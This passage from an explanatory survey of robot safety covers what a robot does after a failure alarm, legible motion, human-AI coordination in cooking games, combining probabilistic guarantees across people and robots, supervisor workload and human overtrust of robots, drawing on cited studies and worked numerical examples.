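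### Choosing what to do after an alarm

Software agents come closest to that assumption. Plaut reports an experiment in which 12 language models did 144 emulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. The instructions may have helped partly by reminding the models about safety. The experiment did not test a safety reminder that left out quitting.

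A robot that stops partway through a task can put someone in danger. For example, its detector may raise an alarm while it is helping a patient out of a chair. If the robot freezes, she may be left half-standing on weak legs, and if it lets go, she may fall. Slowly lowering her back into the chair would be safer. Engineers would have to design and test this fallback in advance, and it would have to work without the part of the system that caused the alarm.

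The robot can also switch to a more conservative filter. If people in the corridor have started to move less predictably, it can assume a higher walking speed and keep a wider margin. This won't help if the camera no longer detects them, in which case the robot needs another sensor or has to stop. Handing over to a person covers more kinds of failure, as long as the robot can stay safe until the person is ready.

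The right choice therefore depends on what has gone wrong, and current detectors are poor at identifying this in new situations. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a probe could identify the type of failure when it raised its first alarm. On a real robot, three versions of the probe were right in 54 to 57 per cent of cases in familiar settings, but in only 13 to 22 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Guessing would have been right in 20 per cent. Because a robot in a new place may not be able to tell failures apart, it should have a fallback that is acceptable for every likely one.

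### A pedestrian away from the crossing

In March 2018, a self-driving test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Plaut cites the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that the crash happened partly because the car could not identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

A detector of unusual inputs might not have caught this. Roads and people are both familiar, and only their combination was unusual, much like the coin in a new place. Asking a remote helper would probably have taken too long.

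Farid and colleagues' approach could have given a warning if the car had already had some close calls. Engineers could have counted how often it recognised people late, with a separate count for people crossing outside crosswalks. If they had a proven bound of 10 per cent on late recognitions, late recognition in six out of ten of those encounters would have been enough for an alarm. An average over all pedestrians might have hidden the problem, because most people in the data may have used crosswalks.

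Plaut lists learning from close calls as an open problem. His proofs assume that similar situations carry similar risks, but a car that misses someone by a few centimetres is in almost the same situation as one that hits them. A simpler safeguard would have been a fallback that slows the car for any object moving into its path, whether or not the software can identify it. The car could then have avoided a pedestrian without recognising them, though it would also have braked for some harmless objects.

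## Teams of people and robots

A car that brakes for anything in its path can protect a pedestrian who never notices it, but a nurse and a robot clearing a table together must each work out early what the other is about to do, or they will reach for the same cup. In larger groups, a guarantee that is strong for each person or robot can still be weak for the group as a whole.

### Expected motion and revealing motion

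*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two properties of a robot's motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares robot motion to handwriting. People who open a friend's diary expect an everyday scrawl, which is predictable but hard to read.

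The formulas assume that people expect a robot to be efficient. Let C(ξ) be the cost of a path ξ, such as its length. The cheapest path is the most predictable, and the score falls as the cost rises:

predictability = exp(−C(ξ))

For legibility, suppose the robot's hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to a possible goal G. The observer's belief in G is then:

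P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

A goal becomes less probable if the path so far would be a detour on the way to it. This is the same reasoning that a robot uses to infer where a person is walking, except that the person now makes the inference. Legibility is the average probability of the true goal during the movement, with a weight f(t) that is larger near the beginning:

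legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Two cups stand 10 centimetres apart, both 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. If each centimetre of movement carries a penalty of 1 and an observer at first considers the cups equally likely targets, the observer's belief depends only on the remaining distance to each cup. The table shows what the observer should believe after the hand has moved 10 centimetres.

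| First 10 cm | Probability of the right-hand cup | Length of the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the cup | 60% | 40.3 cm |
| Bending to the right (6 cm across, 8 cm forward) | 86% | 42.0 cm |
| Directly sideways | 92% | 50.3 cm |

The straight reach is the most predictable, but an observer learns little from it. The bent reach makes the goal much clearer, although its extra 1.7 centimetres cut its predictability score by more than four fifths.

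Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that beyond a certain amount of exaggeration, people became less confident about what the robot was doing, even though moving directly sideways would be clearer still according to the formula. The formula doesn't capture this effect because it includes only the two cups as possible goals, and somebody who sees the hand go sideways may conclude that it is reaching for something else. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner therefore limits how far a path may depart from the expected one.

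### Tea orders and a hallway

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested whether legible motion helps people work with a real robot. Eighteen people filled tea orders with the robot. It reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch ingredients from bins of the same colour. Each participant worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion, the last of which avoids collisions but may twist about.

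In the main test, the cups for the order stood close together. Participants identified the right cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Functional motion was much worse than either, though the researchers had deliberately picked its least legible paths. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

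The time to complete the order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Some participants guessed the cup early, then looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion, but they did not feel safer with it. They also tended to rate it as closer to what they had expected. In an online follow-up, 16 people watched videos without having to guess a goal, and they chose the predictable motion as the expected one about 70 per cent of the time. People seem to regard motion as natural if it makes their own job easier.

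The same idea can reveal what a robot has inferred about a person. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm while the robot guesses the target and helps. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the arm's motion shows the robot's current guess, which could let the person correct a wrong one early.

In a corridor, the robot's destination is usually obvious and the useful information is which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared five controllers in a hallway 2 metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth while a robot came towards them at 0.33 metres per second. They rated it on nine-point scales:

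| What the robot's motion was designed to reveal | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, adapted to the person's predicted path | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Passing side, adapted to how the pair were already moving | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Passing side, chosen at random beforehand | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Nothing (collision avoidance only) | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People changed speed less abruptly with any of the passing-side controllers than with the other two controllers, but they rated the robot as more competent only when it adapted its choice of side to them. A clear signal is of limited use if it shows that the robot will go where the person was about to walk. The destination controller did badly because the most direct path down a hallway is already the most legible one, so the robot drove straight down the middle.

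Goyal and colleagues model distraction by dividing the cost in the observer's formula by a number that grows with inattention. If that number is 4 in the cup example, the observer's belief drops from 86 to 61 per cent after the bent reach and from 60 to 53 per cent after the straight reach. In a second study with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers to move smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this. The participants in the first study were 22 years old on average and fairly familiar with robots, so a patient with a walking frame may respond differently.

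### Partners trained on copies of themselves

A robot can also learn teamwork by trial and error. In self-play, an agent (a program that chooses actions) practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why it works less well for cooperation.

When an agent in a competitive game prepares for a perfect opponent, a person's mistakes can only help it. In one example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent chooses a plan that earns 8 points if its human partner does the matching part. If the partner does something else, the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

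Copies of an agent can also settle on conventions that no human would guess. Agents that learned the card game Hanabi together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

Carroll and colleagues studied teams of people and AI agents in a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup. They recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three agents in five kitchens. Two of the agents had trained only with other agents. The third had trained with a model of human play, learned from about 16 recordings of human pairs per kitchen. It scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

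The failures were easy to recognise. In one kitchen, a self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting at it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents would only go round in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. More self-play doesn't help, because it makes the agent more specialised.

### Working with a stranger

Since 2019, researchers have mostly tried to vary the training partners, because an agent that has practised with many kinds of partner should cope better with a new one. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to follow different conventions. Of the agents tested in its user study in the ring-shaped kitchen, only the resulting agent had a higher average score with people than an expert human partner did.

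Carroll and colleagues had also suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens, because it could not rely on habits that suit only one. Later research partly supported this. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on a simple task in which two players must meet at the same goal. It coped with new goal locations but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners in varied places.

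Zhang and colleagues call their method Cross-Environment Co-Play. It has two stages:

1. Several agents each learn by self-play across many randomly generated environments. The researchers save an early, a middle and a late version of each, which gives them partners with different habits and levels of skill.
2. A new agent practises with these fixed partners, again in many environments. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates what its partner will do.

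Seventy-three people recruited online then played short games of Overcooked with this agent and five others, in random order. The new agent scored significantly higher than the others across two kitchens. Participants also found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Four of the other agents had trained in the test kitchens, which the new agent had never seen.

This is good evidence that an agent can cooperate with a stranger in a new place without first collecting data on human play. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a collision in Overcooked causes only a brief delay. An agent can therefore earn a high score even if it often bumps into its partner. The test also used only two kitchens.

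The score may also differ from what a person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes more moves. An agent trained only with partners who cook efficiently with onions spoils this person's plan. Zhang and colleagues' partners differ in habits and skill, but they all learned to maximise the same score. A hospital robot trained this way might work smoothly with hurried staff but disrupt a patient who is deliberately walking slowly.

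### When people know the old version

People adapt to robots as well. Carroll and colleagues noticed that one self-play agent always took the same route to deliver soup, even when a person was in the way. During the game, participants learned to keep clear of that route. The researchers suggest this is partly why the self-play agents did less badly with real people than with a simulated person, who could not learn.

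A team's performance can therefore depend on what people have learned about a robot's faults. Suppose the corridor robot always keeps to the right, even when the left would be faster, and staff have learned to pass it without thinking. Engineers then install an update that lets the robot choose the faster side, which saves 1 second per encounter. In 30 of the next 100 encounters, the robot chooses the left, the nurse steps the same way, and they lose 6 seconds each time sorting it out. These delays add up to 180 seconds, which is more than the 100 seconds the update saves.

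A simulation with fixed human behaviour would miss this loss, and so would a trial with new users, because neither includes people with the old habit. Engineers should therefore test updates on people who know the previous version, and measure near-misses as well as time. The loss may shrink as staff learn the new behaviour, but a robot that doesn't always use the same side gives them less of a pattern to learn. If only some of the hospital's robots have the update, staff can't rely on any habit unless they can tell the robots apart.

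Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested people with an updated version of an agent they already knew, so their results do not show how large the problem is or how long it lasts. The risk is probably greatest for rare behaviour. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot's fallback behaviour be simple and recognisable, but if an update changes how the robot stops in an emergency, people might not recognise the behaviour when they most need to.

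### Adding up the guarantees

A robot in a crowd has to avoid everyone at once. Suppose it predicts a region for each of ten people, and each region holds that person's position with probability 0.95. The probability of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the ten separate miss rates, so:

P(all ten are inside their regions) ≥ 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

This addition, known as the union bound, is as conservative across people as across the time steps of a single path. The true figure would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, if the misses were independent, and 95 per cent if they all happened in the same scenes.

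To guarantee 95 per cent for the whole group, the engineer has to divide the allowed miss rate of 0.05 among its members:

| People near the robot | Bound for the group if each region holds 95% of the time | Needed per person for 95% overall | Fewest calibration recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 19 |
| 5 | 75% | 99% | 99 |
| 10 | 50% | 99.5% | 199 |
| 20 | 0% | 99.75% | 399 |

Higher percentiles also mean wider regions, and in a busy corridor twenty wide regions may leave no free floor at all.

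The engineer needs less data when calibrating on the largest error in each scene, because 19 exchangeable scenes are then enough for the whole group. But a margin calibrated on scenes with three people may be too small for scenes with ten, because the largest of ten errors tends to be larger than the largest of three.

Risks also add up across robots. If a hospital calibrates ten robots separately, each with a confidence parameter δ of 0.05, it can be only 50 per cent confident that all ten guarantees are valid. If 20 robots each have 50 encounters a day and fail in one encounter in a thousand, the hospital should expect an average of one failure a day.

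### Robots that treat each other as fixed

Two corridor robots driving towards each other at 1 metre per second each need 2 seconds and 1 metre to stop. When they have to start braking depends on what each one's engineers assume about the other:

| Assumption about the other robot | Gap at which to brake |
|---|---|
| It stands still | 1 m |
| It brakes at the same time | 2 m |
| It may keep going | 3 m |

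If both robots use the first assumption, they collide at a combined speed of about 1.4 metres per second, although each would have stopped safely in front of a stationary object. The second assumption saves a metre compared with the third, but it is safe only if both robots detect each other in time and both sets of brakes work. Engineers can check this more easily for two robots from the same maker than for a robot and a person. The third assumption is the safest, but both robots may stop and wait, so they also need a rule about which goes first.

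Robots that calibrate their margins on one another's past behaviour can make a less obvious version of this mistake. When one robot widens its margin, it swerves more and becomes harder to predict, so the others widen theirs.

Suppose each robot needs a margin of 0.4 metres plus 0.4 times the sum of the other robots' margins. For n robots with equal margins r:

r = 0.4 + 0.4(n − 1)r

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, the margins settle at 0.67 metres with two robots. With three, they settle at 2 metres, too wide for most corridors. With four, the equation has no positive solution, and the margins grow with every recalibration. A fourth robot can thus destabilise the whole fleet even if it is identical to the other three. As with recalibration for one robot, the combined sensitivity must stay below 1 for the margins to settle, but here it grows with the number of robots.

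Updating one robot at a time does not solve this problem, because each update makes the other robots' data outdated. Cherenson and Panagou calibrate on whole missions with every robot present, which at least measures the robots' joint behaviour. Those data cover only that fleet, so engineers would have to collect data from new missions before adding a robot.

### One supervisor for many robots

A person often oversees several robots and steps in when one asks for help. A simple estimate of the largest number she can handle, called fan-out, is:

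fan-out = 1 + (time a robot works alone) / (time it takes to help it)

The language-model robot that Ren and colleagues tested in an office kitchen asked for help in 67 per cent of its runs. If each run lasted 5 minutes (a made-up figure) and included at most one request, a robot would ask about every 7.5 minutes. If an answer took half a minute, a robot would work alone for 7 minutes between answers, and one person could handle 15 robots. If the person needed another half-minute to look at the scene and understand the problem, they could handle only 8.

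Even this is an upper limit, because it assumes that the requests arrive one after another. Robots with the same software tend to have trouble for the same reason, such as gurneys along the walls at a shift change. If eight robots ask for help at once and each needs a minute, the last one waits seven minutes. A hospital should therefore base the number of robots on how long a robot can safely wait when many need help at once.

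Taking over direct control is harder than answering a question. The supervisor has to notice the alarm, understand what is happening and choose an action while the robot keeps moving. If the corridor robot and a walker approach each other at a combined 2.4 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 12 metres during a 5-second takeover. The robot then needs another 3.8 metres to stop safely, so the alarm would have to come when the walker was almost 16 metres away. A supervisor who was busy with another robot might need 10 seconds, which would increase that distance to nearly 28 metres.

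Few corridor encounters give a supervisor enough warning to take over, so the robot's own filter has to stop it. The supervisor can then decide what the robot should do next. For slower hazards, engineers should plan with the takeover time of a distracted supervisor, not the average one, just as they have to use the slowest run of a person detector. Takeover time is also likely to grow as the robots improve, because a supervisor who rarely has to intervene has less reason to watch.

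### Why people trust too much

Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is how far a robot supports appropriate reliance. Trust is well calibrated if people rely on the robot where it works and not where it doesn't. Experience alone is a poor guide to rare failures. A nurse who has seen a robot make 200 deliveries without a problem will probably stop checking, but a robot that fails in 1.5 per cent of deliveries has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 200 without a failure.

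Seeing a robot fail doesn't necessarily stop people from trusting it too much. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and a fire alarm sounded. Outside the room, the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door the participant had used to enter.

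All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier. That group is small, but if fewer than 79 per cent of people followed a robot after such a failure, the chance of all 13 doing so would be below 5 per cent. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

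The experiment doesn't establish why participants trusted the robot. They may have assumed that it was built for emergencies, or that the researchers would not let them come to harm. In Georgia Tech's press release, a researcher says, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines." Dragan, Bauman and colleagues saw something similar in the tea study, where people worked comfortably beside an arm that moved erratically. They suggest that the laboratory setting may have led participants to trust the robot too much.

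Pagliarani and colleagues, however, find that drops in reliability can lower trust during an interaction. They also find that the size and timing of errors matter, with errors near the end especially influential. This need not contradict the evacuation result, since people may trust a robot less and still follow it when they have to decide quickly and nobody offers another plan.

A robot has to detect misplaced trust before it can correct it. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) estimates trust from behaviour during a shared task. Its indicators include how quickly a person responds to the robot's movements and how closely their hand speed matches the robot's. This avoids interrupting people with questions, but response speed can also depend on things other than trust, such as a stiff shoulder or being in a hurry.

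An accurate estimate of a person's trust would still not show whether the trust was deserved. High trust might be right on a dry floor, where the robot nearly always stops in time, and dangerous on a freshly polished one. The robot would need to compare the person's reliance with its own success rate in the same conditions, which it doesn't have in an unfamiliar place. It also can't count on people to notice that something is wrong, so a guide robot that has lost its way should lower its pointing arms and show plainly that it is no longer giving directions.
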